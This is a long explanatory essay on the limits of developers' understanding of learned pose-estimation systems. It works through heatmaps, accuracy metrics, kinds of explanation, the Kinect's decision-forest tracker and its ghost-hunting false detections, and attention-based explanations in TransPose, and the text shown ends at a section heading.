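# Why developers cannot fully explain their own learned perception systems

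## What developers of a learned perception system know and do not know

A learned perception system is software that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, using rules fitted to examples. The examples are mostly images that people have labelled. The rules are a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the output agrees with the labels. Learned perception systems include face detectors, programs that find pedestrians for self-driving cars, and pose estimators, which output the positions of the joints in a body or hand. Microsoft's Kinect, a games camera, brought an early pose estimator to the mass market, and animators, physiotherapists and surveillance camera operators now use others.

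The people who build a learned perception system choose the images, the form of the model and the measure of error. They can print every number inside the finished model and count how often it fails. But when it puts a joint in the wrong place, they often cannot say why it chose that particular place.

### From labelled photographs to a trained model

*ViTPose* (2022) defines the task as locating anatomical keypoints, which are named points such as the left knee, in an image. Hidden limbs, cropped figures and differences in size and appearance make this hard. Many systems use the 17 keypoints of COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs: the nose, and the left and right eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Left and right are separate outputs. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of one recent model family, lists the left knee as number 13 and the right knee as number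 14.

*SAM 3D Body* (Yang, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) describes how people supply the right answers needed for a Meta model that recovers the whole body in three dimensions. An existing version of the model predicts joint positions, and trained annotators correct the wrong ones. The annotators also record whether each joint is visible, counting it as not visible if about half its area is hidden.

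The model is a long chain of arithmetic that starts from pixel values. Its parameters are the numbers in that arithmetic, mostly multipliers, that are set during training. In many pose estimators, the chain ends in a heatmap for each keypoint, which is a grid with a score for every image position. The last step can be simple. The smallest version in *ViTPose++* (2022) computes the heatmaps from the model's internal description of the image with a single layer of weighted sums. Nearly all the computation happens in earlier layers, where the numbers are not labeled with what they represent.

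Here is an invented heatmap for the left knee, with the photograph cut into nine cells:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Centre | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Bottom | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The highest score is 0.52, so the program reports the left knee in the left cell of the centre row. If each cell covers 100 by 100 pixels, the keypoint is 50 pixels from the left edge and 150 from the top. Real grids are much finer, but the program locates the keypoint the same way.

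Suppose the annotator had placed the left knee in the cell with 0.41. (A person facing the camera has their left knee on the right of the picture.) The target is then 1 in that cell and, to keep the sum simple, 0 in the other eight. Squaring the nine differences and adding them gives 0.64, or 0.07 per cell, nearly all of it from the two high cells. *Sapiens2* (Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains Meta's current family of human-image models on this kind of squared error, with extra emphasis on the keypoints they predict worst.

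For every parameter, the training software calculates whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the error, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with the next images. No one writes down how to tell a left knee from a right one. The system can come to rely on any cue that lowers the error, including a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Researchers have found a hand pose network relying on one.

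Testing uses labelled images that the developers kept out of training. Ronchi and Perona (2017), in *Benchmarking and Error Diagnosis in Multi-Instance Pose Estimation*, set out the usual measure. Each predicted keypoint gets a similarity

ks = exp(−d² / (2s²k²)),

where d is its distance from the labelled position, s the size of the person in the image, and k a tolerance for that type of joint, which the makers of COCO estimated from 5,000 images that several people had annotated. The average over a person's labelled joints is the object keypoint similarity. A detection counts as correct if this average clears a threshold, and the headline score, average precision, is itself an average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

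Because of that averaging, a model can confuse knees regularly and still get a very good score, so developers may not learn of the problem from the score alone. If 16 of a person's keypoints are exactly right and the left knee is so far off that its similarity is near zero, the average is about 16/17, or 0.94, which passes nine of the ten thresholds.

### The pose estimators of 2025 and 2026

Current systems range from about ten million to five billion parameters. *ER-Pose* (2026), designed for real-time use, has versions with 9.7, 23 and 40 million. The pose model in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) outputs coordinates directly instead of heatmaps, with an uncertainty estimate for each joint along each axis. *From Skeletons to Semantics* (2026) describes a public-safety system that detects people's actions from the 17 keypoints of such a model, at 13.2 milliseconds a frame on a small on-site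 computer. Its developers tried two older pose estimators before choosing this one for its balance of speed, accuracy and scalability.

Sapiens2 is at the large end, with versions from 0.4 to 5 billion parameters. A table in *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026) lists its predecessor with at most 2 billion parameters and 300 million training images. For the new family, Khirodkar and colleagues filtered about 4 billion web images down to 1 billion, each with at least one prominent person. The model first trains on these without joint labels, by filling in masked patches and producing matching descriptions for altered copies of the same picture. It then trains on labelled joints, 308 per person (243 on the face), using studio recordings and 100,000 newly annotated photographs. On 11,000 test images, average precision rises from 76.9 for the smallest version to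 82.3 for the largest. SAM 3D Body, another large Meta model, has an image encoder of 632 or 840 million parameters and was trained on 7 million annotated images.

The developers also have limited knowledge of their own data when datasets are this large. Nobody has looked through a billion photographs, and Khirodkar and colleagues set their filters using small human audits. Image counts can also mislead, since one of the hand datasets used to train SAM 3D Body has 1.5 million frames but only ten people. Some of Yang and colleagues' training data is machine-made, because they fit three-dimensional bodies to photographs with the help of 595 points that another network predicts.

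### Four answers to one wrong knee

In the invented heatmap example, the photograph might show a man sitting with his legs crossed, and the model might have marked his left knee where his right knee is. If a colleague asked why, the developers could give four kinds of answer.

A design account explains the error by the developers' choice of task, data, architecture, training objective and surrounding code. Perhaps the labelled set included very few crossed legs. Perhaps the code mirrored half the photographs to get more training data but failed to swap the labels "left knee" and "right knee". Such an explanation can be enough to fix the error. Developers also explain improvements this way. Yang and colleagues "largely attribute" their gains on upside-down bodies and leg splits to the hard poses they had added to the training set. They may well be right, but the rival models differ from theirs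 in both architecture and data, so the scores cannot separate the two causes.

A behavioural account is based on measured regularities in which inputs make the system succeed, fail or change its output. Such an account explains the knee error well. Ronchi and Perona call this type of error an inversion, meaning that the prediction has a similarity below 0.5 with its own joint and at least 0.5 with a different joint of the same person. They examined the two leading entries of the 2016 COCO competition and found inversions concentrated in the lower body. They attribute this to people's legs often hiding one another and offering few visual cues to tell left from right. One system found people first and then their joints, while the other found joints first and grouped them into people. Both showed the same pattern, which suggests that the trouble lies more in pictures of legs than in either design.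 Crossed legs are still difficult for newer models. Averaged over several tolerances, SAM 3D Body correctly locates 76.4 per cent of body keypoints in the crossed-legs category, against 90.8 per cent in its best category. For the feet, the figures are 58.8 and 92.1 per cent.

With this the developers can tell the colleague that crossed legs are risky, and roughly how risky. They still cannot say what in this photograph pushed the score to 0.52 on the wrong side, but they can fix an error without finding its cause. The SAM 3D Body team sorts its annotated images by keypoint error, looks at the worst, describes each in a few words, and uses those words to search for similar pictures to label.

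The next possible answer is a picture made with an attribution method, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) defines as taking a model and one input and returning a map of how much each part of the input mattered to the output. A common method computes how strongly the output would react to a small change in each pixel. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists several others and calls the results heatmaps, as is common. The name can be confusing because a pose network also computes a heatmap, as a step towards its answer. An attribution map comes from a separate procedure that someone applies to the network afterwards.

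For the wrong knee, the attribution map might be bright over the right shin and shoe. The developers would learn where to look, and perhaps stop suspecting the background. They would not learn whether the angle of the shoe or a fold in the trousers mattered, since both lie in the same bright patch. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that such a map also holds for only one input, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

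A mechanistic account would describe the computation itself, and developers would test it by changing parts of the model. In the invented case, the account might be that a group of units responds to toes pointing to the left of the picture and raises the left-knee score along the leg above, which is the wrong leg when the legs are crossed. The developers can check this by silencing those units, running the photograph again, and seeing whether the score of 0.52 drops below 0.41. If it does not, the account is wrong or incomplete. This is the most demanding of the four answers, and neither the Sapiens2 paper nor the SAM 3D Body paper lists anything of the kind among its contributions. The nearest thing in Khirodkar and colleagues is a set of pictures of the model's internal attention, which falls mostly on people. The pictures show what the model had learned before it was trained to find joints,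 so they don't explain any particular keypoint.

Which of these four accounts the developers had, and which they only appeared to have, is the yardstick for every case that follows.

### Secrecy, training and scale

People often call such systems opaque. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company may keep its model and data secret. A reader may lack the training to follow the code and mathematics. The model may also be opaque because machine learning, at the scale at which it becomes useful, optimises a huge number of quantities, and the result need not match the way people reason.

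Developers face neither secrecy, which disclosure would fix, nor a lack of training, which education would fix, because they have the files and know how to read them. (A team that builds on another firm's model can face secrecy about that component, as any outsider would.) Scale remains an obstacle even for a skilled person with full access. The largest Sapiens2 model performs about 15.7 trillion arithmetic operations on one image. Someone checking one operation per second without a break would need around 500,000 years. The time required is probably the lesser difficulty, because the complete list of operations would not show which ones amount to recognizing a left leg.

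Khirodkar and colleagues deliberately built no explicit knowledge of the human body into the first stage of Sapiens2's training, arguing that hand-made assumptions would get in the way of scaling. The model learned from the data whatever it uses to tell left from right, so no one can look it up in the design.

### What "interpretable" can mean

People usually ask for an interpretable model as the remedy. Lipton argued that this phrase has no agreed meaning and that papers use it to mean at least two different things.

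One is transparency, some grasp of how the model works, which has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Current pose estimators are clearly too large to be simulatable. It is less clear whether parts of a large vision network can be given a meaning, which a mechanistic account attempts to do after training. Lipton adds that a big enough decision tree or list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

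The other meaning is post-hoc explanation, which is information drawn from a finished model that need not reveal how the model works. Attribution maps, written justifications and displays of similar training examples are all of this kind. Post-hoc explanation is attractive because developers don't have to give up any accuracy to use it. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, and Lipton remarks that the way they decide may be distinct from the way they explain.

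He also argues that people want more than a test score because what training optimises differs from what matters in use. His example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, and in the records they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The prediction was correct, but using it to decide who should get treatment first could have killed people. An account of the model's behaviour based on the same hospital records would not have revealed this danger.

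### Faithfulness and usefulness

An explanation can therefore be judged separately on faithfulness and usefulness. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes. It is useful if it helps someone find a fault, predict the next failure, or decide when to rely on the output.

An explanation can be faithful to the model or useful to people without being both. The full record of 15.7 trillion operations is perfectly faithful but helps nobody. Suppose, however, that developers believe their model fails on crossed legs because it has seen too few examples, when the actual cause is the angle of the shoe. They add ten thousand pictures of crossed legs, which happen to show shoes at every angle, and the error goes away. Their wrong explanation led them to a fix, but the same belief will mislead them when someone with turned-in feet stands upright. Lipton worried about a worse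 case, in which people tune explanations to satisfy an audience and end up with ones that are plausible but misleading.

Researchers test faithfulness and human understanding in different ways. A common check on the faithfulness of an attribution map is deletion, in which researchers blank out the pixels that the map ranks highest and record how fast the model's score falls. Insertion does the reverse, adding the top-ranked pixels back first. *ConEx* (2026), which presents a new attribution method, compares nine methods on the same network and the same bird photographs. The deletion scores, where lower is better, range from 8.2 for the new method to 15.5 for the worst. Maps of the same model can therefore differ considerably in faithfulness, and people cannot tell how faithful a map is by looking at it. *ConEx* measures human understanding separately, and the new method ranks first there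 too. The paper presents this as support for the view that faithful explanations are easier to understand, but the evidence is weak because one method can rank first on both measures for unrelated reasons.

One test can also easily affect the results of the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) studies how well people can interpret large vision models, in part by scoring where participants click on an image against an attribution map. Scoring the same clicks against a map from a different method gave lower scores, for one model 0.74 instead of 0.86. The ranking of the six models stayed broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.71, but with so few models that could still be chance (p = 0.11). A participant's score depends partly on the map used as the answer key, and a person can agree closely with an unfaithful map and still be wrong about the model.

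## Microsoft's Kinect: a body tracker that showed figures in empty rooms

Microsoft released the Kinect in November 2010 as a $150 accessory for the Xbox 360 games console. It measured the distance to everything in front of it and let players control games by moving their bodies. Microsoft discontinued it in 2017. According to The Verge's *Ghosts in the Kinect* (2025), ghost hunters are almost the only people still buying one. They point it at empty rooms and wait for a stick figure to appear on the screen, which often happens.

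The Kinect's body tracker should be easy for its developers to explain. It is older than the neural networks that now do most pose estimation, and the rules it learned are yes-or-no tests on distances, which a person can read one at a time.

### Why the team worked from single frames

In September 2008 Mark Finocchio of the Xbox group emailed Jamie Shotton, a vision researcher at Microsoft, to ask for help. Fitzgibbon reproduces the email in *Blue Skies, Ground Truth*, his slides about the project. The Xbox group already had a prototype that tracked players accurately, in real time and in general poses. But it needed initialization, worked for only a limited range of body types, and could not keep up with agile players.

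Many trackers of that period used a model of the body and searched for the pose that best matched the image. Fitzgibbon estimates that there are around 10¹³ poses for a whole body, far too many to try. A tracker can shorten the search by trying only poses similar to the one it found in the previous frame. But if that pose was wrong, the next search starts in the wrong place, and the tracker may not recover.

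If a tracker fails on any one frame with probability p, its chance of failing at least once in n frames is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 30 frames a second, five minutes is 9,000 frames. Fitzgibbon works this out for two failure rates:

| Failure rate per frame | After 1 second | After 1 minute | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 83.5% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 16.5% | 59.3% |

So a tracker that gets 9,999 frames in 10,000 right will more likely than not lose the player within five minutes. This calculation treats the frames as independent. Real frames are not, because a difficult pose stays difficult for many frames in a row, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The team decided to estimate the pose separately from each frame so that a mistake in one would not affect the next. Such a method also keeps no record that the room was empty a moment ago.

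The simplest single-frame method is to compare the new image with every stored example and copy the pose of the closest one. When the team tried this, it took 500 milliseconds a frame, but the Kinect delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. The method also needs an example close to every pose. Fitzgibbon roughly estimates that a whole body has 10¹² poses, whereas each of four separate parts has only a little over 10³. The team therefore divided the body into parts and recognised those, which took 5 milliseconds.

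### From a depth image to a skeleton

*Efficient Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, by Shotton, Girshick and colleagues, describes two versions of the method and presents them as part of the research behind the Kinect's skeletal tracking. Both start from a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance in metres instead of a colour. The Kinect measures these distances by projecting a pattern of infrared dots and detecting how objects deform it, so the method works in the dark and is mostly unaffected by the colour of people's clothes.

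Software then separates the player from the background. Shotton and colleagues assume this step is done in pre-processing and say only that a depth camera makes it much easier. All later steps work on the foreground pixels.

The main version gives every foreground pixel one of 31 body-part labels. These include left and right hands, elbows, knees and feet, with the head, torso and limbs divided into smaller pieces. Fitzgibbon calls the result a virtual harlequin suit. The designers centred some of the labelled patches on joints, so a program that finds the left-knee patch has very nearly located the knee joint.

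To choose a label, the program puts the pixel through a series of tests. Each test compares the depth at two places near the pixel u:

f(u) = z(u + δ₁/z(u)) − z(u + δ₂/z(u)).

Here z(u) is the depth at u, and δ₁ and δ₂ are offsets, which training chooses separately for each test. The answer is yes if f(u) is at least a threshold τ, which training also chooses. A distant player covers fewer pixels, and dividing the offsets by the depth shrinks them to match, so the test reaches the same spot on the body at any distance. In about half of the tests tried during training, δ₂ is zero, so the test compares the pixel with one neighbour. If an offset leads to the background or off the edge of the image, the program uses a large constant as the depth there.

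In an invented test, δ₁ points straight up with a length of 100, δ₂ is zero, the threshold is 0.5 metres and the background constant is 10 metres. For a pixel 2 metres away, the program reads the pixel 100/2 = 50 pixels above it.

| Pixel | Its depth | Where the offset leads | Depth there | f(u) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man's forehead | 2 m | 50 pixels up, to the background | 10 m | 8 m | yes |
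| His breastbone | 2 m | 50 pixels up, to his neck | 2.05 m | 0.05 m | no |
| His forehead, after he steps back | 4 m | 25 pixels up, to the background | 10 m | 6 m | yes |
| The top of a rubbish bag | 2 m | 50 pixels up, to the background | 10 m | 8 m | yes |

The test distinguishes the top of an object from its middle. It returns the same result for the bag and the forehead, as long as the earlier step left the bag in the foreground.

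A single test gives only a weak signal, so the method chains tests into a decision tree, where the answer to each test determines the next one. Fitzgibbon's slides follow two pixels through a toy tree. The first test for both is whether a certain depth difference exceeds 60 millimetres. One pixel then goes on to a test at 20 millimetres and the other to a different test at 25. In the full-size trees, a pixel goes through about 20 tests before it reaches a leaf. The leaf stores the proportions of body parts among the training pixels that ended up there, for example 70 per cent left hand, 20 per cent left wrist and small amounts of other parts. A decision forest is a set of such trees, and the program averages the proportions from all of them.

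The last step estimates joint positions from the body-part labels. For each joint, every pixel contributes a weighted point at its own position in space, pushed back a few centimetres because joints lie under the skin. The weight is the probability that the pixel belongs to the relevant body part, multiplied by the square of its depth to make up for distant bodies covering fewer pixels. A clustering procedure finds where the points are concentrated and reports each place as a possible joint, with a confidence equal to the total weight of its points.

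In the other version of the method, the leaves store likely distances and directions to the joints. A pixel on a visible shoulder can then help predict the position of a hidden elbow.

In the closing slides, Fitzgibbon adds that the joint positions are "not the whole story", because a later stage fits a skeleton to them. That stage uses previous frames and constraints such as limb lengths. The team could safely bring back previous frames once it had a method that recovered by itself.

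### Training on computer-generated people

Shotton and colleagues recorded actors wearing markers as they danced, kicked, ran, drove and navigated menus. Many of the 500,000 frames were nearly identical, so the team kept a pose only if at least one joint was more than 5 centimetres from its position in every pose already kept. They transferred the remaining poses, about 100,000, to 15 computer models of men, women and children. For each training image, the software picked a model and a pose at random, turned the figure, varied its height and weight by up to 10 per cent, added hair and clothes, and placed the camera roughly where it might stand in a living room. It also imitated the faults of a real depth camera, such as missing pixels and spots of noise.

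The software that drew these people could also colour in their body parts, so nobody had to label the training images by hand. In the standard experiments, the forest had three trees. Each tree was trained on 600 million pixels, with 2,000 taken from each of 300,000 images.

Training builds a tree from the top. At each branching point (a node) the software generates 2,000 pairs of offsets at random and tries 50 thresholds with each, so it has 100,000 candidate tests. It keeps the test that leaves the body parts least mixed, measured by entropy:

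H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each body part among the pixels in a group. Suppose 100 pixels reach a node, 50 from heads and 50 from feet. Their entropy is 1 bit. One candidate test sends 45 head pixels and 5 foot pixels to the right and the other 50 to the left. Each group now has an entropy of 0.47, so this candidate beats any test that leaves the groups closer to half and half. The software then repeats the procedure in both groups, down to a depth of 20. Training three trees on a million images took about a day on 1,000 processor cores, and each finished tree had roughly 500,000 nodes.

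The developers therefore know exactly why each test is in the tree. It sorted the pixels that reached its node better than the other candidates tried there. This explanation is true, but it is the same for every test in the forest and doesn't explain how a particular test helps identify a body part such as an elbow.

Shotton and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways. The first is the share of pixels labelled correctly, averaged over the body parts. Their charts of this measure end at 60 per cent, while random guessing among 31 labels would get about 3 per cent right. Each joint position depends on many pixels, so many of them can be wrong without much harm. The second measure counts a proposed joint position as correct if it lies within 10 centimetres of the true one. On this measure, the version that votes directly for joints reached a mean average precision of 0.730 with one tree and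 0.770 with three, where 1 would mean exactly one correct proposal for every joint.

The main test set had 5,000 computer-generated images, in poses held back from training. Another had 8,808 real frames of 15 people and was easier, probably because the poses were less varied. Both sets showed only people, so a tracker that mistook every armchair for a person could have earned the same scores.

### What a developer can read in the forest

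If the program labels a pixel on someone's left wrist as "right hand", a developer can list every test the pixel went through, about 60 across the three trees, with the depths and thresholds involved. They can also look up the training pixels that ended in the same leaves, and change one depth in the image to see how the path changes. This gives a full mechanistic account of one label, which is more than the developers of current pose networks can offer.

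The whole forest is harder to explain, only partly because of its size. About half of the nodes contain tests, roughly 750,000 in all. Someone reading one per second without a break would finish in under nine days, but would still have only a list of statements like "the depth a little way up and to the left is at least 8 centimetres greater", and no short rule for what a left knee looks like. A test deep in a tree also means little without the earlier answers that led to it. The same test may separate knees from shins in one branch and necks from shoulders in another.

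Shotton and colleagues looked for larger patterns by plotting the offsets that training had selected across the entire forest, which turned out to be very unevenly spread. They could not turn the plot into a description of the body, but they used it to choose better candidates for a second round of training, which made training more efficient and slightly improved accuracy. They also displayed images whose pixels had reached the same leaf. These pixels tended to have similar surroundings, but the joints could lie in quite different directions. They described two example tests in words. One uses an upward offset and gives a large value near the top of the body, and the other may help to find thin vertical structures such as an arm.

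Otherwise the developers explain the system mostly by its design and experiments on its settings. It works at any distance because the formula divides by depth. It copes with different body shapes because the training images contained them. They also say where they are unsure. They did not establish which variations in their artificial people mattered, a question they call "fascinating" but outside the scope of the work. Adding training images stopped helping much at around 100,000. They listed three possible reasons and judged from a further experiment that the trees had probably run out of capacity. They were also surprised that trees trained to sort body parts located most joints better than trees trained on joint positions, and offered a cause they "believe" may be responsible.

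The developers still understood their tracker well enough to improve it. They repeatedly recorded actors, generated images, trained the tracker and tested it, each time adding poses that the previous round had missed. They could also name typical failures, such as crossed arms, where the differences in depth are slight, and poses that the training data lacked.

### No label for furniture

All 31 labels are parts of a body, and the probabilities in a leaf add up to one. A foreground pixel therefore always gets some mixture of heads, elbows and feet, even if it comes from a chair. The classifier had no label for a pixel that wasn't part of a body, and training never required one because every training pixel came from a person.

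The method can still output no joints. The search for a joint starts only from pixels where the probability of the relevant body part exceeds a minimum, and the developers set these minimums between 0.05 and 0.3. If a pixel's probability is spread evenly over the 31 parts, each part gets 1/31, or about 0.03, which is below every minimum. Shotton and colleagues add that a program can discard joints with low confidence, though this also removes some real ones.

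These safeguards work on furniture only if the forest gives no body part a high probability there, and nothing in its training made it do so. If the depths around the knot of a rubbish bag lead to a leaf where the probability of "head" is 90 per cent, the knot is treated as 90 per cent likely to be a head. The simulated camera noise may have made the problem worse, although nobody seems to have checked. It trained the forest to find bodies despite spots and missing pixels, but the training data included no examples of noise without a body.

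It is less clear whether the finished product had a separate check for people. Shotton and colleagues describe research behind one component of it. The skeleton fitting that Fitzgibbon mentions would presumably reject figures with impossible limbs, but it could still accept a bag and a shelf that lay a plausible arm's length apart. Microsoft could also have put a check in the step that separates the player from the background. Neither source describes such a check in the shipped software, though there may have been one. If there was, it missed plenty of false figures. Windows Central's *Long live the Xbox Kinect* mentions stick men on vacuum cleaners, and Gizmodo Australia's *The Xbox Kinect Might Be Dead But It's Still Used For Ghost Hunting* (2020) says that the Kinect had a reputation for picking up second players who did not exist.

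### How a games accessory became a ghost detector

*The Xbox Kinect and Paranormal Investigation* (Biddle, 2017) traces the fashion for hunting ghosts with the Kinect to the horror film *Paranormal Activity 4*, released in October 2012. Anthropology News points out that the Kinect in the film reveals a child's ghost as a complete apparition, whereas the real device shows only stick figures. Ghost hunters soon connected Kinects to laptops, pointed them at rooms in supposedly haunted houses, and took the stick figures for spirits.

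A small trade followed, in which sellers fix a Kinect, which costs about $20 second-hand, to a handle and a tablet and charge $400 to $600 for what they call an SLS ("structured light sensor") camera. Fun 107's *Ghost Caught on Film Making Music in Massachusetts Mansion* credits the invention to Bill Chappell, who makes equipment for paranormal research. It also presents footage from one of these cameras as showing a suspected spirit playing several musical instruments. Higgypop's *How Ghost Hunters Use SLS Cameras To See Ghosts* lists the camera's ability to work in total darkness and record what it displays among its attractions.

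Sellers of SLS cameras are fairly open about the false detections, though they would not call them that. Andy Bailey, who founded a shop for ghost hunters, told The Verge that users point the camera where there are no people and that it will "often" show a skeletal image anyway. He recommends using it alongside other instruments. Sam Ashford, who runs another shop, attributes the camera's popularity to its ability to make stick figures out of humanoid shapes, including "faint or translucent" ones.

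### What the public was told

Microsoft was in the best position to explain the figures. Its Kinect for Windows team published *Ghost hunting with Kinect* on Microsoft's *Kinect for Windows Product Blog* on 27 January 2016. The post is about investigators who had filmed an "anomaly" flying across a room in a house near Miami's airport. It also links to a supposed spirit dancing in an antique shop and another sitting on a couch. The team makes "no claims" that the Kinect will help anyone document a ghost, but in the same sentence calls its body tracking and depth sensing "optimal tools for detecting and recording potential paranormal activities". The team never mentions that a body tracker can report a body where there is none. The post was obviously meant as fun, and the Miami video used a newer Kinect whose tracker may have differed from the one of 2010, but a sentence about false detections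 would still have told readers more than the rest of the post did.

Imaginative Universal's *Ghost Hunting with Kinect* (2013) had been blunter, stating that the Kinect cannot find ghosts, although it might reveal bugs in its software. Its writer was an independent developer who normally promoted the device and held Microsoft's MVP title, for outside experts on its products. The published method points to a cause other than the correctable coding mistake that "bug" suggests. The program may run exactly as written and still draw a skeleton on a chair, because it has no label for chairs and never trained on one. Microsoft would have needed new training images, an extra label or a separate check, because correcting a line of code could not have fixed the problem.

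Sceptics and journalists most often offer the general explanation that a system built to find bodies will sometimes find them in furniture or noise. Skeptoid explains that the software tries to superimpose a stick figure on whatever is in front of it. According to The Verge, which gives the fullest version, the Kinect "assumes that it's always looking at" a human body. In the same article, Jon Wood, a science performer with a show about ghost-hunting equipment, compares this to people seeing a face in a piece of toast.

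This explanation fits the published method well. It is consistent with the 31 labels, and it accounts for the figures' jitter, since the method computes the joints anew in every frame and the noise varies between frames. The later use of previous frames would have smoothed out some of this jitter. But The Verge overstates the point a little, because a tracker that always assumed a body was present would constantly draw one in every empty living room, and the method can discard weak candidates.

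The Verge also describes conditions that probably make the figures more common. Ghost hunters carry the camera by hand in dark rooms, where infrared light from their other cameras and torches can disturb the dot pattern. Wood similarly told Windows Central that in poor conditions the Kinect is "filling in the gaps". The developers had instead chosen the range of camera positions to suit a home living room, though they did list ambient light as a cause of camera noise. Handheld use and infrared lamps plausibly contribute, but The Verge reports no trial with the lamps off or the camera on a tripod, so readers cannot tell which condition matters, or how much.

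Biddle goes into the most technical detail and gets some of it wrong. He writes that the Kinect times the journey of its infrared light, and that programmers labelled every body part in frames gathered from people's homes. According to Shotton and colleagues, the sensor uses structured light, and software generated and labelled the training images. Fitzgibbon's slides list the home recordings as test data. These errors hardly affect the conclusion Biddle wants readers to draw, that the software estimates body parts from examples and can be wrong. A ghost hunter who believed his explanation would make better decisions despite its errors.

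### Why this bag, in this frame

Biddle also joined a group of ghost hunters in the basement of an old mansion, where they pointed a Kinect at some shelves, a sink and several packed rubbish bags. A stick figure appeared on one of the bags.

The general explanation covers this figure, but it would cover a figure on any of the other bags or on the sink equally well, so it doesn't explain why the figure appeared where it did. TechNewsWorld's *Ghost Hunters Kinect With Spirits* remarks that sceptics "can't explain" the figures but are sure that they are nonsense. That is unfair, since there is a general explanation, but it is reasonable if it means that sceptics can't explain why the tracker identified this bag as a body in this frame.

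A developer with the right files could have produced that account for the Kinect. They would save the depth image and check which pixels the software had treated as foreground. If the bag covered 5,000 pixels, those pixels would go through about 300,000 tests in the three trees, and a short program could list the leaves that gave the most weight to each joint. The developer would then look at the training images behind those leaves. Perhaps the knot of the bag stuck up with empty space on both sides, as a child's head does above the shoulders. The developer would test that idea by flattening the knot in the saved image and running the program again, and would reject it if the skeleton still appeared.

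Neither Microsoft's post nor The Verge's feature gives this kind of explanation. More thorough attempts may exist, since Neowin's *Ghost hunter discovers the superior Kinect technology to track ghosts* refers to an in-depth 2014 Polygon report. But to trace a detection through the trees, an outsider would have to extract them from Microsoft's software. In Burrell's terms, this is opacity through secrecy, and it adds to whatever difficulty its own makers have in understanding the forest. Outsiders can still experiment by turning the bag round, removing it, or putting the camera on a tripod, and recording each time whether the figure remains. This gives a behavioural account of one false detection, which would probably satisfy most people who wanted to know about the bag.

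The public probably did not need even that much. Somebody who has paid $500 for an SLS camera wants to know whether a stick figure is evidence of a spirit, and that depends on how often the camera shows one when there is no spirit. If it did so in 30 per cent of ten-minute sessions in ordinary basements, a figure would multiply the odds of a ghost by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, even if the camera never missed a real one. Since the odds start out tiny, they would stay tiny. Biddle asks why ghost hunters never try their equipment in places that are not haunted. That experiment would measure how often the camera shows false figures, without anyone having to examine the software. Microsoft could also have run it and published the result, as Twitter later did with a study of its photo cropper.

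Even a better explanation might not have changed many minds. The Verge points out that newer software can track skeletons from an ordinary colour image, but ghost hunters still use the 2010 tracker because they want its false detections. Wood writes that a cheap electromagnetic field meter that flashes at the slightest disturbance is likewise more popular than an accurate one that stays still.

Other users of the Kinect had more reason to ask about a particular frame. Two months before the post about ghosts, Microsoft's blog announced that the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had cleared a rehabilitation system that used the Kinect. If such a system shows a patient's straight knee as bent, the therapist needs to know the cause, not just that trackers sometimes make mistakes. If the cause was a loose trouser leg, the patient can change it, but if it was something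 about the exercise itself, earlier measurements may also be wrong.

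## TransPose and XPose: attention maps and keypoint contributions as explanations

Unlike the Kinect's forest, a neural pose network has no readable tests that a developer could follow from a photograph to a left knee. Two research teams tried to recover part of the explanation. Yang, Quan and colleagues (2020) built *TransPose*, a network whose internal weights they read as showing which image regions mattered for each keypoint. In *XPose*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) took existing networks and measured how much each keypoint helps in locating the others.

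### Attention as a weighted sum

TransPose begins with convolutional layers, which combine each pixel with its neighbours and reduce the photograph to a coarse grid. Each position in the grid has a list of numbers describing what is there. A transformer then lets each position take in information from every other, and a final set of weighted sums turns the result into heatmaps.

The operation that moves information between positions is called attention. For a position i, the network multiplies a list of numbers computed from i with one computed from each position j, then rescales the results into weights a that are positive and add up to 1. The new description of position i is

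zᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where xᵢ is the old description and vⱼ is another list of numbers computed from position j.

Yang and colleagues explain TransPose's predictions using the last of its several attention layers. To explain where the model places a left ankle, they take the position i where the ankle's heatmap peaks and mark every position j whose attention weight aᵢⱼ exceeds a small threshold. They call the marked region the dependency area. They argue that the weights show the relative contributions of these positions, because the steps after this layer treat each position separately and in the same way. In support, they calculate how strongly the keypoint scores at i respond to a small change in the description at j, and get approximately aᵢⱼK + B, with the same K and B for every position. The calculation assumes that the later steps are linear and the weights are fixed, although the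 weights also depend on the image.

Even if one accepts the approximation, it describes how sensitive the score is to a change at each position, and a position's contribution also depends on what is there. Suppose a dog hides someone's left ankle, and only three positions get any weight:

| Position | Attention weight | Effect of its content on the left-ankle score, per unit of weight | Contribution |
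|---|---|---|---|
| Left knee | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Right ankle | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

In this invented case, the attention map is brightest at the left knee, but the right ankle contributes twice as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for text models, mentions this mismatch among the known problems with raw attention weights, and a proposed fix that accounts for the size of the weighted vectors. The map also leaves out xᵢ, which the network adds unweighted.

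The other difficulty is that by the last layer, a position no longer describes only its own patch of the photograph, because the convolutional layers and earlier attention layers have mixed in information from elsewhere. A high weight on the right ankle's position might therefore bring in information from the hip.

### The ankle behind the dog

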